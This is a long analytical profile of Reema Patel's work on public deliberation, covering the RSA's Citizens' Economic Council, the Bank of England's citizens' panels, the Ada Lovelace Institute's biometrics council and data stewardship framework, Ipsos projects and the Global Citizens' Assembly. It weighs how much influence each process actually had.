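# Reema Patel: public deliberation from the RSA to the Ada Lovelace Institute, Ipsos and AI governance

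## Early career and the RSA: citizens deliberating on economic policy

Reema Patel is a British researcher and practitioner of public deliberation, a process in which members of the public hear evidence on an issue, discuss it and reach considered views or recommendations. After early jobs in local government and public participation, she ran the Citizens' Economic Council from 2016 to 2018 at the RSA (the Royal Society for the encouragement of Arts, Manufactures and Commerce, a London charity that does policy research). She then joined the founding team of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a data and AI research body established in 2018, where she worked on participatory data stewardship, the idea that people should help govern how data about them is used. In the early 2020s she led deliberative engagement at the research company Ipsos. She now works through her own firm, Elgon Social, and research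 networks, and she contributed to Public Voices in AI, a UK project that ran from April 2024 to March 2025.

### Juries, assemblies and the ladder

An opinion poll records what people think before they have looked into a question, while a deliberation is meant to show what similar people would think afterwards. A citizens' jury does this with usually one or two dozen people chosen to reflect the population. A citizens' assembly is larger, usually selects its members by lottery, and makes recommendations to a public body.

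*Building a Public Culture of Economics* (2018), by Patel, Gibbon and Greenham, gives the example of a citizens' jury on economic policy run by the accountancy firm PwC. In July 2010 PwC brought 24 people, broadly representative of the population, to Coventry to draw up criteria for the government's coming Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets. In November, after ministers had announced their decisions, 18 of the jurors met again in London to discuss the result and look at particular policies. The jurors could advise and criticise, but ministers were free to ignore them.

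*A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, a 1969 article by the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein, ranks participation on eight rungs by how much power citizens get. Arnstein dismissed the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, as non-participation, and called the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism. She thought citizens held real power only on the top three: partnership, delegated power and citizen control. The International Association for Public Participation (IAP2) later drew up a five-level spectrum: inform, consult, involve, collaborate, empower. Arnstein was criticising authorities that consult people and then do as they like, whereas an official using the spectrum can choose "consult" as a respectable option. The two are therefore not quite equivalent, although people often treat the spectrum as the same ladder with fewer rungs.

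Patel studied philosophy at Cambridge. She worked on policy for Essex County Council and the New Local Government Network, a think tank, and then for Involve, a charity that promotes public participation. She also worked for Sciencewise, a government programme that helps policymakers hold public dialogues on contested science and technology. Sciencewise seems to have influenced her later work most, since she argued for public involvement in economics by analogy with science, and her team later proposed an economic version of the programme.

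### The Citizens' Economic Council

Matthew Taylor, then the RSA's chief executive, announced the idea of the Council in his annual lecture in 2015, before Patel became involved. Patel managed the programme, which began in June 2016. Kayshani Gibbon, a research assistant in the RSA's economy team, supported it and co-wrote both main reports. Tony Greenham, who directed that team and had worked in banking and business, was the third author of the final report and edited its text. Two charitable funders, the Friends Provident Foundation and the Barrow Cadbury Trust, paid for most of the work.

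The Council's stated aims shifted slightly. Its prospectus, the RSA's *Economics for everyone*, listed economic literacy among the needs the Council would serve, along with transparency, accountability and more creative policy. By 2018 Patel and colleagues wrote that deliberation was not a tool for public education. They now wanted to test whether citizens who engage with economic policy understand it better, gain more influence over the economy, and make policy better and more legitimate.

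The plans also shrank. In *Citizens can and should be involved in the process of shaping economic policy* (2016), Patel promised a stratified sample of 50 to 60 people "from across the UK", live-streamed sessions, and new policy ideas in time for a general election in 2020. But every member lived in Greater London or Greater Manchester, and the election came in June 2017, in the middle of the deliberations. According to Patel and Gibbon's *Citizens, Participation and the Economy* (2017), the RSA hired a recruitment agency, which filled quotas for characteristics such as sex, age, ethnicity and social grade. The agency also used snowball sampling, in which recruits bring in acquaintances. This reaches people who ignore ordinary invitations, but it is not random selection, and participants' friends may resemble them in ways that quotas don't catch. The RSA paid members for their time and travel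 and held the meetings on Saturdays.

Before the Council met, the RSA team held 11 half-day workshops around the country, called the Economic Inclusion Roadshow. The team went to places such as Port Talbot, Oldham, Glasgow and Clacton-on-Sea, and held separate sessions with care workers, disabled people and others whose experience might get lost in a general meeting. Stories from the roadshow then served as material for the Council.

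The Council met as two groups of 25 to 30 people, one in London and one in Manchester. Each group met one Saturday a month for four months to discuss markets, economic institutions, work and economic choices. For a fifth day, 37 people from both groups met in Birmingham to discuss democratising the economy. Just over 50 economists, officials and other experts took part in the programme. Members could stop any speaker who used jargon, and they did so over 64 different terms. "GDP" and "quantitative easing" were among the most frequent. In one exercise, with the economist Özlem Onaran, members had to agree who should get a seat as the number of chairs fell, which led them to debate need, sharing and universal provision.

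The main product was a Citizens' Economic Charter. The groups listed 20 values, ranked them, wrote descriptions and merged their two drafts in Birmingham under seven headings, from fairness to accountability. The charter does not mention the size of the state or the level of tax. Patel and colleagues take this as a sign that deliberation can produce shared goals and still leave room for political argument. But agreement may have come easily because few people oppose fairness. Patel and Gibbon report that members found it much harder to work out how to put each value into practice.

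Finally, the RSA used an online platform to ask the public three questions that had come out of the Council, and collected 47 policy ideas. One of the three winning ideas was an independent website where companies would post their terms and conditions in plain language.

Participant totals for the programme vary, partly because it had so many parts. The final report lists 59 people on the Council. The interim report lists 54, and the difference probably comes from replacements for members who dropped out, whose feedback the RSA counted only later. Adding the 190 people on the roadshow to the 59 gives 249, which others quote as "around 250 citizens". The interim report's figure of over a thousand covers citizens and RSA Fellows (the society's members) whom the team engaged on the online platform. Only the Council members deliberated over several days.

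### Three benefits and the evidence for them

Patel and colleagues claim that good public engagement improves policy, makes it more legitimate and strengthens citizens' agency, by which they mean people's capacity to act on and influence the economy. They support some of these claims better than others.

The evidence is strongest for an effect on members' sense of agency. Members voted electronically on the first and fourth days on how much influence they had over the economy, and the share answering "don't know" fell by about half. Very few ever felt that they had a lot of influence, which was probably accurate. Two in three reported a significant increase in their sense of agency. In a poll of 36 members before the 2017 election, 81% in London and 87% in Manchester said that discussing economics had had some or a significant effect on their confidence as voters. One member joined a political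 party and was thinking of standing for the local council. These results are encouraging, but the numbers are very small. The team had no comparison group, the wellbeing survey reached only people who were still there at the final summit, and its questions asked directly how much impact the Council had had, which encourages favourable answers.

Patel and Gibbon base their case for legitimacy on a survey they commissioned from the polling company Populus in early 2018. In it, 47% of respondents said they would trust economic institutions more if ordinary citizens took part in economic decisions through juries and similar events. These respondents were predicting their reaction to a process they had not seen. Patel and Gibbon acknowledge that voting data from the Council's own members, who had taken part in such a process, showed no clear rise in trust in economic institutions. They suggest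 that trust might grow if institutions ran such processes at scale and responded to them, though the Council could not show this.

The claim about better policy has the least direct support. No institution had agreed to act on the Council's advice, so there was no policy to compare before and after. The evidence offered consists of the charter, the crowdsourced ideas, accounts from experts who found the sessions instructive, and cases from elsewhere, such as participatory budgeting in Paris, where residents propose and vote on projects for a share of the city's investment budget. This evidence makes the claim plausible, but testing it would require a decision that citizens' advice had changed.

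### Is economics too technical for lay people?

In 2016 Patel raised the objection that public deliberation on economic policy should not work because most people lack the necessary training. She answered that the more experts dominate a field, the more likely they are to neglect questions of value, citing genome editing and synthetic biology, where a narrow technical approach can miss the ethics. Patel and colleagues add that economists' technical judgements are hard to separate from the values and assumptions behind them, and that citizens know things about living in the economy that aggregate statistics don't show.

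The best evidence that lay people can cope with the trade-offs comes from a Manchester group that worked on diet and health. It first proposed a tax on sugary food. Several members then objected that the tax would fall hardest on people with low incomes, since high-sugar foods are often cheaper, a problem they identified without an economist's help. An expert also warned that an outright ban on sugar would provoke a backlash. The group settled on gradual cuts to the sugar in drinks and processed food, clearer labels, health education and subsidised sport.

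Corinna Hawkes, a food policy professor who advised the sessions, was more guarded. In comments that Patel and Gibbon print, she wrote that some participants' views rested on intuition and that the sessions, which ran over five Saturdays, left too little time to explain why things are more complicated in practice. She added that her own understanding did not make her the holder of knowledge either.

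The reply works better for some decisions than for others. Government spending priorities are a question of values. Setting an interest rate to meet an inflation target that ministers have already fixed is much more a matter of forecasting, so citizens mainly contribute information, though that can still be useful. In *Climbing the Public Engagement Ladder* (2018), Andrew Haldane, then chief economist of the Bank of England, recalled telling charities in Nottingham in 2016 about the economic "recovery" and finding that nobody in the room recognised it. He later plotted output by region and found that it had passed its pre-crisis peak only in London and the South East.

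### What the Bank of England did

The final report's recommendations mostly concern who should set up such processes. The report recommended that combined authorities and councils build citizen engagement into devolution deals, and that the Treasury commission Citizens' Reference Panels (a Canadian relative of the citizens' jury) before major decisions such as the Budget. It also recommended that government fund independent scrutiny of economic policy and open a centre of expertise modelled on Sciencewise. It asked the Bank of England to pilot a standing panel for each of its 12 regional Agents, the staff who collect economic intelligence around the country. Officials would present data to each panel and hear how policies would affect its members, and the results would inform the Bank's policy committees. Citizens would not take the final decision under any of the panel proposals, but an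 institution that departed from their advice would have to explain why.

Haldane responded at the RSA on 6 March 2018, in the speech that contains the Nottingham story. He joked that officials who call a recommendation bold usually bury it, but announced that the Bank "intends implementing in full the RSA's recommendation" and would begin setting up regional councils that year.

The first panel met in Derry/Londonderry in November 2018, and by February 2020 the Bank of England had held 23 events with 492 people. In the Bank's *The UK economy* (2020), the independent chairs who oversaw it write that the launch followed the RSA's recommendation, and they name the RSA among the experts who advised on the design. The claim that the Council influenced the Bank is therefore sound as far as the panels go, since it is supported by a published proposal, a public promise and this acknowledgement.

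However, "in full" is too strong. The Bank held events of about 24 people, whom it selected from those who had registered, and people who volunteer for such events are an unusual group. Under-25s made up 5% of attendees, compared with 14% of the population, and people earning less than £20,000 made up 28%, compared with 39%. Three-quarters of attendees agreed that the event had increased their trust in the Bank. The discussions covered housing, jobs and debt, and the chairs wrote up the themes. This is closer to consultation than to a jury that hears evidence and works towards a recommendation. Haldane placed the panels on the "involve" and "collaborate" rungs of a ladder that he attributed to Arnstein, but the five levels he listed are IAP2's. Arnstein's own ladder classes listening without sharing power as tokenism.

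Much of the Bank's outreach also owes nothing to the Council. By the time of the speech, the Bank was already publishing simplified versions of its reports, Haldane was touring the country to meet charities and community groups, and the Agents had begun to see charities and trade unions as well as companies. In a comment that Ekklesia carried, Haldane said the Bank had been climbing the ladder "for a number of years" and that the RSA report would be "a spur" to do more, which seems a fair description.

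Whether the panels have changed policy is harder to establish. Joseph, Lam and McMahon (2021), in *The public economist*, report that a monthly survey of the panels' online community informed the Bank's Monetary Policy Report of May 2020, when the pandemic had made ordinary data slow and unreliable. They call the exercise a proof of concept. According to the Bank of England's *Your voice 2025* (2025), 469 people attended 18 panel events in the year to February 2025, and staff now summarise what they hear in the reports the Monetary Policy Committee receives before each interest rate decision. The Bank also asked Johnny Runge of King's College London for an independent review. According to the summary in the Bank of England's *Citizens’ Panels programme*, people who attend report more trust and better understanding, but it is "not always easy to see exactly how feedback affects policy".

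Patel's own contribution is even harder to isolate. CSaP's *Reema Patel*, an undated profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, credits her with advising the Bank on public engagement before she joined the Ada Lovelace Institute, and presents Haldane's speech as an endorsement of that work. Haldane did name her in the speech, but alongside Taylor, Gibbon and Greenham, and he endorsed their joint recommendation. The profile also lists her as a member of the Bank's Central Bank Digital Currency Engagement Forum, a group of outside stakeholders whom the Bank consults about a possible digital pound. She serves there as an expert adviser rather than as a convener of citizens.

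## The Ada Lovelace Institute: public deliberation about data and biometrics

In 2018, the year the RSA programme ended, Patel joined the Nuffield Foundation to help set up the Ada Lovelace Institute. The Foundation, a charitable trust that funds research on social policy, created the Institute with partners including the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute to make data and AI "work for people and society". The Foundation committed £5 million over five years, according to its *Azeem Azhar appointed to the board of Ada Lovelace Institute*.

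Patel's title is still programme manager at the Foundation in the listing for *The Ada Lovelace Institute* (2019), a recording of her talk from November 2018. She was head of public engagement when Dawn Walter interviewed her for the podcast episode *Making Data and AI Work for People and Society*, and later became an associate director. Throughout, she led the Institute's research on public attitudes and public deliberation.

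Later biographies, including those from NatCen, a social research organisation, and the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy in Cambridge, say she "co-founded" the Institute. The Institute itself describes her as "part of its founding team", which is safer wording because the Foundation established the Institute and others there had leading roles. The Centre for Science and Policy's *Imogen Parker*, for example, names Parker as the strategic lead in developing the Institute.

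### What people think of facial recognition

The Institute's largest early project concerned biometrics, technologies that identify or classify people by bodily features such as the face or fingerprints. By 2019 police in London and South Wales had tried live facial recognition in public places, and campaigners were challenging them in court. For the Institute's *Beyond face value* (2019), YouGov surveyed 4,109 people aged 16 and over online that July.

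Respondents' support for facial recognition depended heavily on its purpose. Assuming appropriate safeguards, 70% would permit the police to use it in criminal investigations, but only 49% in day-to-day policing. Just 7% accepted it for tracking shoppers in supermarkets and 4% for judging the personality of job candidates. Most (55%) wanted the government to limit police use to specific circumstances, while 65% opposed banning police use altogether. Nearly half (46%) thought people should be able to consent or opt out. The figure was 56% among respondents from ethnic minorities, though there were only 236 of them.

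Some of these results depend heavily on the wording. For instance, 71% agreed that police should be able to use the technology in public spaces "provided it helps reduce crime", but whether it does is one of the main points in dispute. The Ada Lovelace Institute's press announcement also overstated one result. It reported that 29% were uncomfortable with police use "in any circumstance", but the question described only one scenario, in which officers compare CCTV footage from crime scenes with a police database.

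Only 53% of respondents said they knew anything about facial recognition. The Institute concluded that most people did not know enough to have an informed opinion, which made the survey a weaker guide to public opinion but supported holding a deliberation. It announced a Citizens' Biometrics Council the day it released the results. It also called on companies to stop selling and using facial recognition in the meantime, so it had taken a position before the Council met.

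### The Citizens' Biometrics Council

The Council was part of the programme Patel led, but it was the work of a team. Aidan Peppin, a researcher at the Institute, wrote its report, *The Citizens' Biometrics Council* (2021), with contributions from Patel and Parker. The report explains that the engagement firm Hopkins Van Mil recruited the participants and facilitated the workshops, while the Institute researched the evidence, found the speakers and analysed the discussions.

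The Institute planned for 60 members, half from around Bristol and half from around Manchester. Some withdrew because of the pandemic, and 50 people took part in most of the workshops. A market research agency selected members for a mix of characteristics such as age, ethnicity and income, and for a mix of attitudes to the use of data, which helps to avoid a group made up of people who already distrust technology. The Institute paid them for each workshop. Peppin does not claim the members were statistically representative.

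The workshops ran from February to October 2020 and totalled 60 hours, probably across both groups, since the original plan gave each group three weekends of two six-hour days, or 36 hours. Lockdown stopped the meetings in March, and the groups finished on Zoom in the autumn, in sessions of up to two hours. Members questioned speakers from the Metropolitan Police, the campaign group Big Brother Watch, the digital identity company Yoti and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK.

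The Institute also held separate "Community Voices" workshops for people from ethnic minorities, disabled people and LGBTQI+ people, with seven to twelve participants in each. These groups suggested topics before the Council began and commented on its findings afterwards, and at least one person from each sat on the Council. This only partly worked, since LGBTQI+ participants pointed out that the Council had talked much more about racism than about prejudice against gay and transgender people. Peppin attributes this partly to the Black Lives Matter protests that summer.

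Members tended to judge a use of biometrics by who gained from it. Few minded unlocking a phone with their face. When they discussed a gym that had replaced its membership cards with facial recognition, one member liked not having to remember a card, while another objected that gyms "aren't renowned for their data security". Members wanted consent to be a real choice, but they also saw that if everyone could opt out of police facial recognition, criminals would be the first to do so.

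The Council finished with 30 recommendations on what is or isn't OK in the use of biometrics. Members drew them up in small groups, and Peppin prints them in the members' own words as a range of conclusions rather than a consensus. Some conflict. One would require 99% accuracy in police systems and at least 95% elsewhere, while another would require 100%. These figures mean little without a definition of which errors count, because a system can find nearly every wanted person and still flag many innocent people. Other recommendations include a Biometrics Act with prison among its penalties, an independent body with "teeth", and no large-scale rollout until laws are in place. The Institute grouped the recommendations under three aims: stronger legislation, a single independent overseer, and minimum standards for design and use.

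The Institute took some precautions against steering Council members towards its own call for a pause. An oversight group that included people from the police, industry and the ICO advised on balance, although several of them also spoke to the Council or reviewed the report. The Institute also hired an outside firm, Ursus Consulting, to evaluate the process. The Council members' views differed somewhat from the Institute's. Many saw good reasons for police and border forces to use biometrics, and they did not think a sweeping ban would solve the problem.

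### What the regulator did with it

The ICO had supported the Council from the start, and in November 2022 it brought 30 of the members back to comment on its plans for guidance on biometric data. They met online three times, for just over five hours in total. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Listening to the public* (2023) reports that members generally welcomed the ICO's response to their earlier recommendations but doubted whether it had the powers and capacity to stop unacceptable uses. Many still wanted new legislation.

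The ICO released its draft guidance for consultation in August 2023 and said the sessions had "helped us in framing what the law expects" of organisations. This shows that a regulator sought and considered the Council's advice. But the ICO did not point to any passage it had changed as a result, so the effect on the guidance is uncertain.

The ICO later commissioned its own survey from the research agency Revealing Reality, which questioned 3,216 people in February 2025. Of these, 63% were comfortable with the police using facial recognition, compared with 67% in 2019. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 2019 question was about identifying suspects and witnesses from crime-scene footage, while the 2025 question was about police use in general. When the ICO asked specifically about identifying suspects from CCTV or social media footage after an incident, 77% were comfortable.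 Comparing these more similar questions would suggest that support rose.

The scales differed too. In 2019 respondents gave a score from 1 to 10, which has no middle point, and the Institute counted 6 to 10 as comfortable. (The ICO's report gives this range as 5 to 10, apparently in error.) The 2025 survey used seven options from "very uncomfortable" to "very comfortable", so people could choose the middle one. This may partly explain why only 18% were uncomfortable in 2025, compared with 29% in 2019.

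### The pandemic and the data divide

During the pandemic Patel's team tried out a rapid online deliberation on what would give people confidence in technologies for leaving lockdown. The main example of her work from this period, though, is a survey, reported in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *The data divide* (2021). Patel was lead author, with significant contributions from Elliot Jones and Peppin, and the report was part of a partnership with the Health Foundation. The polling company Survation interviewed 2,023 British adults by telephone in January and February 2021. Telephone interviews were a sensible choice for a study of digital exclusion, since an online panel would have missed the people most affected by it.

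Patel and her co-authors define the data divide as the gap between people who have access to data-driven technologies and feel some control over them, and people who do not. In the survey, 19% had no smartphone, 14% had no broadband and 8% had neither. Disabled people, people on low incomes and those most at risk from COVID-19 were among the most likely to go without. Sixty per cent of respondents had never heard of symptom-tracking apps. Ethnicity made little difference to most answers, but 49% of respondents from ethnic minorities feared that vaccine passports would lead to discrimination against them, compared with 31% of white respondents.

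The survey is good evidence of unequal access and awareness. Patel and her co-authors also argue that people who are offline are missing from datasets and have less say in how technologies develop. Both claims are plausible, but a survey of attitudes can't test them.

### Participatory data stewardship

Patel set out her general approach most fully as lead author of the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Participatory data stewardship* (2021). The report responds to scandals such as Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data for political advertising, and to the distrust they caused. The Institute defines data stewardship as collecting, managing and using data responsibly, in a way that is "participatory and rights-preserving". This definition excludes a hospital that looks after its records perfectly but never consults its patients. It is clearer to define stewardship as looking after data on behalf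 of the people it concerns, and to call it participatory when those people take part.

People can have a stake in how data is used even if the data doesn't describe them. If a medical database contains few patients from ethnic minorities, for example, researchers may overlook how a disease affects people from those minorities. Patel and her co-authors call everyone whom a use of data might affect its "beneficiaries", which is an optimistic term because the group includes people whom the use harms.

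Drawing on more than 100 cases, they sort ways of taking part under the five headings of the IAP2 spectrum.

**Informing** means that an organisation tells people what it does with data. Helsinki and Amsterdam, for example, keep public registers of the algorithms their services use, so that residents can carry out an "armchair audit". Patel and her co-authors ask whether people without technical training can do this.

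**Consult.** The organisation asks for people's views, for example through surveys or public meetings, and tells them how it has responded. The team behind CityVerve, a project to put networked sensors around Manchester, attracted 1,000 people to workshops and reached another 11,300 through art and performance. Patel and her co-authors do not name a decision that this participation changed.

**Involving** people means letting them learn about an issue and advise on it early enough to shape the decision, usually through deliberation. From 1986 to 2011 the Danish Board of Technology, a public body, ran consensus conferences in which lay people questioned experts and reported to parliament. Two of these panels advised against public funding for food irradiation and genetic modification, and parliament endorsed the advice.

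When people **collaborate**, they negotiate with those who control the data. One mechanism is data donation, as in UK Biobank, which holds samples and health records from 500,000 volunteers who can withdraw at any time. Calling this collaboration seems generous, because the right to withdraw gives donors little say over who uses their data while they stay. Data-sharing schemes could also build deliberation into how they are run, but the Institute had found no successful pilot of this by 2021.

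**Empower.** People make the decisions themselves, with advice from experts. Salus Coop, a health data cooperative founded in Barcelona in 2017, worked with citizens to write a licence for the data its members donate. Researchers may use the data only for health research run by public or non-profit bodies, and must make the results available free of charge. Members can change their terms or cancel access at any time.

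The difference between "consult" and "empower" is who makes the final decision. Suppose a drug company wants to buy access to patients' records. A hospital that consults its patients could find that most of them object, explain why it disagrees and sell access anyway. It would still have kept its promise, in the Ada Lovelace Institute's wording, to "listen to, acknowledge and provide feedback" on people's concerns. Under Salus Coop's licence, the company could not have the data. Giving patients better information or more time would improve the hospital's consultation, but it would not give them the final decision.

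### Where the Biometrics Council belongs

Patel and her co-authors list the Citizens' Biometrics Council under "involve", which fits its method. Members heard evidence, questioned people who use and regulate the technology, and wrote their own advice, which is far more than receiving information or answering a questionnaire. The Council does not reach "collaborate", because members never negotiated with the police or the government over what either would do. It is even further from "empower", because nobody had to follow the recommendations.

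But the framework's promise to people at the "involve" level is that their concerns will be "directly reflected in data governance". The Institute could not make that promise, because it governs no biometric data. Judged only by its members' influence, the Council of 2020 was closer to a very thorough consultation. The 2022 session had a stronger link to a decision, as the regulator was still writing its guidance, but it gave members only about five hours. The levels combine how deeply people consider a question with how much influence they have over the answer, although the two can vary separately.

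### Tokenism, and whether higher is better

The Council's position illustrates an old objection that participation can be tokenistic. An institution may consult people to lend legitimacy to something it would have done anyway, and participants may come away thinking they had more power than they did. Patel and her co-authors accept that this happens, and give the example of Toronto, where Sidewalk Labs, a Google affiliate, proposed a "civic data trust" as part of its plan for a waterfront district. They argue that the public agency involved could have asked residents what they expected before entering the partnership, instead of taking the partnership as given and asking about the details.

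They reply in part that organisers should be clear about which level they are offering. They also cite the Gunning principles, which British courts use to judge consultations. Under these principles, a body must consult before it has made up its mind, give people enough information and time, and conscientiously take their answers into account. They also present participation as an addition to legal rights, never a replacement. These are good answers to careless organisers but weaker ones against an organisation that wants a token exercise, because being clear about the level doesn't oblige it to offer a higher one. The Gunning principles have force because courts can review the decisions of public bodies, but much of the data at issue belongs to private companies.

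A second objection is that a ladder implies that higher is always better. A data cooperative gives its members a lot of power, but joining one takes time and confidence, so it may empower a small and unusual group. A survey gives each respondent almost no power but can reach thousands of people, including those who would never attend a meeting. Patel and her co-authors make much the same point about cooperatives. They add that no single method is right, that methods can complement one another, and that transparency and consultation may be enough where a use of data already has broad support. However, they also say that the "end goal" of participation is a state in which people can be empowered. Their reply to the objection would be stronger if they had explained how to choose a level for a given decision.

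### How the idea has developed

The Institute returned to the subject in *Participatory and inclusive data stewardship*, a review by two of its researchers, Field Reid and Modhvadia (2024). Patel, by then at the Digital Good Network and her own firm, was principal investigator of the joint programme behind the review and wrote the review's foreword. Field Reid and Modhvadia conclude that more participation does not necessarily mean more power, and give the example of organisations that rely on donated data but allow donors little control over it. This is also the difficulty with placing UK Biobank under "collaborate".

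The review also treats inclusion, meaning attention to which people take part and how, as a separate aim from participation, and finds the methods for it less developed. A scheme could give its participants real authority and still leave out the people its decisions affect most. Patel's 2021 framework had raised the question of whom to involve, but only alongside the five levels. In her foreword, Patel stays closer to Arnstein, who, she writes, saw inclusion and participation as "inextricably linked" and judged both by whether power shifts.

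The foreword also draws on the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries. Patel describes data as a shared resource of this kind. The comparison supports collective rules for data, but it explains less well why they are needed. Overfishing leaves fewer fish for everyone, while many people can use the same data without using it up, as the 2021 framework itself noted, and the danger is more often that someone uses the data against the people it describes.

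Field Reid and Modhvadia judge that there is not yet enough evaluation to tell whether the hopes for participatory stewardship are realistic. Practice is most mature in health, where patient involvement was already well established. Most of the schemes they found were data trusts, in which trustees manage data on other people's behalf, and many proposed mechanisms remain theoretical or have little track record. Patel writes in the foreword that the programme's next publication will offer new thinking on how to assess its impact.

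## Ipsos and the Global Citizens' Assembly: deliberation across countries

Patel left the Ada Lovelace Institute for Ipsos in January 2022 and became head of deliberative engagement in its Qualitative Research and Engagement Centre. According to Research Live's *Ipsos Mori appoints new head of deliberative engagement in the UK*, she planned to run dialogues and deliberative studies for the company's existing clients. She was also expected to help Ipsos do more of this work abroad, where it operated in more than 90 countries.

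At the RSA and the Institute, Patel's teams had mostly chosen their own topics and then tried to interest the authorities in the results. At a research company, the client usually brings the question and often has a decision to make. This gives participants a better chance of influencing a decision, but it also lets the client choose what they discuss.

Patel seems to have left Ipsos during 2024. She still held her post there when she wrote an article before that July's general election, but by the time of the 2024 review of data stewardship she was working through her own firm, Elgon Social. Her biographies overlap partly because she already had a role at the Digital Good Network, a research network, while she was at Ipsos. The team page for Ipsos' *Qualitative Research and Engagement Centre* still lists her, but the page is undated and its newest project is from April 2023.

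Her best-known international project at Ipsos was the Global Science Partnership for inclusive climate action. It was part of the UK's presidency of COP26, the UN climate conference held in Glasgow in November 2021. She joined Ipsos after the conference, but the UK kept the presidency until the next one a year later. NatCen's biography says she directed the partnership and developed the Inclusive Policymaking Toolkit, a six-step process for making public engagement a routine part of policymaking. The toolkit drew on pilots around the world.

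The toolkit addresses a weakness of the Citizens' Economic Council, which deliberated before any institution had agreed to use its advice. But a good process doesn't give officials a reason to act on what they hear. None of Patel's biographies mentions a climate policy that changed because of the partnership, so the partnership is better evidence of her experience running projects across countries than of influence on governments.

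### Four deliberations before the 2024 election

Before the 2024 election, Sue Gray, an adviser to the Labour leader Keir Starmer, raised the idea of using citizens' assemblies in policymaking. To show what such processes could add, Patel summarised four projects that Ipsos led between 2022 and 2024 in *Informing the 2024 Election Agenda*. Ipsos ran the projects for different partners and on different questions, and Patel compared the results afterwards, so no single group of citizens deliberated on the election as a whole.

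One of the four, run with King's College London, discussed the cost of living and revived the name of the RSA's Citizens' Economic Council. Participants wanted emergency help to go first to the most vulnerable people, and taxes to fall more on wealth and unearned income and less on work. They also wanted taxes and benefits to change gradually rather than at sharp thresholds, where a small pay rise can cost someone a lot of support.

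Ipsos held workshops in Manchester and Birmingham for the Economy 2030 Inquiry, a study of Britain's economic strategy. Residents accepted that their cities needed growth but doubted that the benefits would "trickle down" without deliberate policies, and they worried about its effect on housing costs. A fourth group, in a dialogue for Sciencewise and the Government Office for Science, discussed how to reach net zero emissions. They were wary of relying too much on particular technologies, especially if these made inequality worse.

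Overall, Patel found that participants consistently stressed fairness, equity and sustainability. Like the values in the RSA's charter, these are hard to oppose. The project on NHS waiting lists in Coventry and Warwickshire is more informative because it shows what participants disagreed about. They broadly accepted that the NHS could use data about patients' medical conditions to decide who should be treated first, but were divided over whether it should also consider social factors that affect health. Some thought fairness meant putting clinical urgency first, while others thought it meant evening out health outcomes between groups. Some also feared that officials would generalise about groups without looking at individual circumstances.

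A party writing an election manifesto would have to choose between those two versions of fairness, and the deliberation at least makes the choice clear. The article gives no participant numbers and doesn't compare people's views before and after, so it can't show how much the deliberation changed them.

### An assembly for the whole world

These projects each took place in one country. The Global Citizens' Assembly, which the Iswe Foundation convenes, tries to do the same for the whole world. It builds on an assembly that Iswe and other organisations founded for COP26. According to RIFS's *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis Evaluation Report*, 100 people from around the globe spent 68 hours over 11 weeks in 2021 discussing how humanity could address the climate crisis fairly and effectively. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) explains that the organisers also set up community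 assemblies and wanted to build citizens' power independently of institutions, rather than relying only on governments to act on the results.

The second assembly, on food and climate, met online from January to March 2026. Selection had three stages:

- An algorithm picked points on a map of the world. Denser populations had a higher chance of selection, and Bürgerrat's *Climate and food from a global perspective* notes that regions under threat from climate change were slightly over-represented.
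- At each point a local organisation, the "community host", recruited five to ten candidates.
- A second algorithm chose one candidate from each point, so that the whole group would resemble the world's population in gender, age, education and other characteristics. Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly* describes these last two stages.

This produced 105 members from about 60 countries and territories. The method is sensible because nobody has a list of everyone in the world. However, the lottery only chooses among people the hosts have found, and hosts are likely to find people who already know or trust them. The RSA's use of snowball sampling had a similar drawback. The final stage can balance the group by age or education, but not by willingness to join a global assembly.

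Hosts also gave members practical support and translation, and the organisers paid them for their time. According to the Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies*, members worked in groups arranged by time zone. They first compared their own experience with evidence from experts, then used scenarios to consider what they wanted from the future. Finally, they weighed who would gain and lose from different approaches and drafted recommendations. The 14 three-hour sessions totalled 42 hours, much more than most of the deliberations in Patel's earlier career.

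The assembly agreed 22 "Calls to Action". Rich Wilson, Iswe's chief enabling officer, describes some of them in *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (Democracy Without Borders, 2026). Members found it hardest to agree on farm subsidies, most of which now reward the scale of production. They wanted at least three-quarters to reward sustainable practice instead. They also voted to protect forests and phase down industrial animal farming. They favoured binding standards and penalties for companies and governments that profit from clearing forests, and rejected putting the main burden on shoppers.

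Every call had at least 85% support, so if everyone voted, up to 15 members could have dissented on any one call. Support for the position on forests and animal farming rose by 29 percentage points during the deliberations, including among people from livestock farming communities. Wilson writes that nobody "engineered" this. The shift is good evidence that members changed their minds, but the organisers chose the speakers and materials, and without a comparison group it is hard to separate the effect of the evidence from the effects of framing or social pressure. The organisers did take advice from people with different interests. Global Citizens' Assembly's *A global network driving citizen-led governance* lists advisers from both the Alliance for Food Sovereignty in Africa and the agrochemical company Bayer.

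### What happened at COP30

The assembly's main political link is with Brazil, which hosted the COP30 climate conference in November 2025. Iswe and its partners worked with the Brazilian presidency to set up a "Citizens' Track", a regular route for citizens' deliberations into the climate talks, and launched it at the conference. Túlio Andrade, the presidency's chief strategy and alignment officer, argued in a video for the Global Citizens' Assembly that citizens' assemblies could be the missing model for international climate action.

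The members first met in January 2026, so their recommendations came too late for COP30. Iswe presented them at London Climate Action Week that summer, according to Community Organisers' *Global Citizen's Assembly* (2026), and hopes to feed them into later UN talks. Brazil belongs to a coalition that has endorsed the process. That is more official support than the RSA's Council had when it started, but endorsing a process doesn't commit a government to its results, and Wilson writes that "whether governments listen now is up to them".

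It is unclear how much of this was Patel's work. Her Tech Policy Press biography says she "directs the Global Citizens' Assembly", while her People Powered profile says only that she works on it and that Iswe leads it. Both describe Public Voices in AI, which ended in March 2025, as current work, so they were probably written well before the members met. The assembly's list of partners and advisers doesn't name her, but it doesn't list staff either. She probably had a leading role while Iswe was preparing the assembly, but the biographies don't show whether she ran the sessions in 2026 or directs the assembly now.

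### The case for a global assembly on AI

In March 2025, Patel and Wilson argued in the online magazine Tech Policy Press for a global citizens' assembly on AI. Others have since argued for involving citizens in international AI governance.

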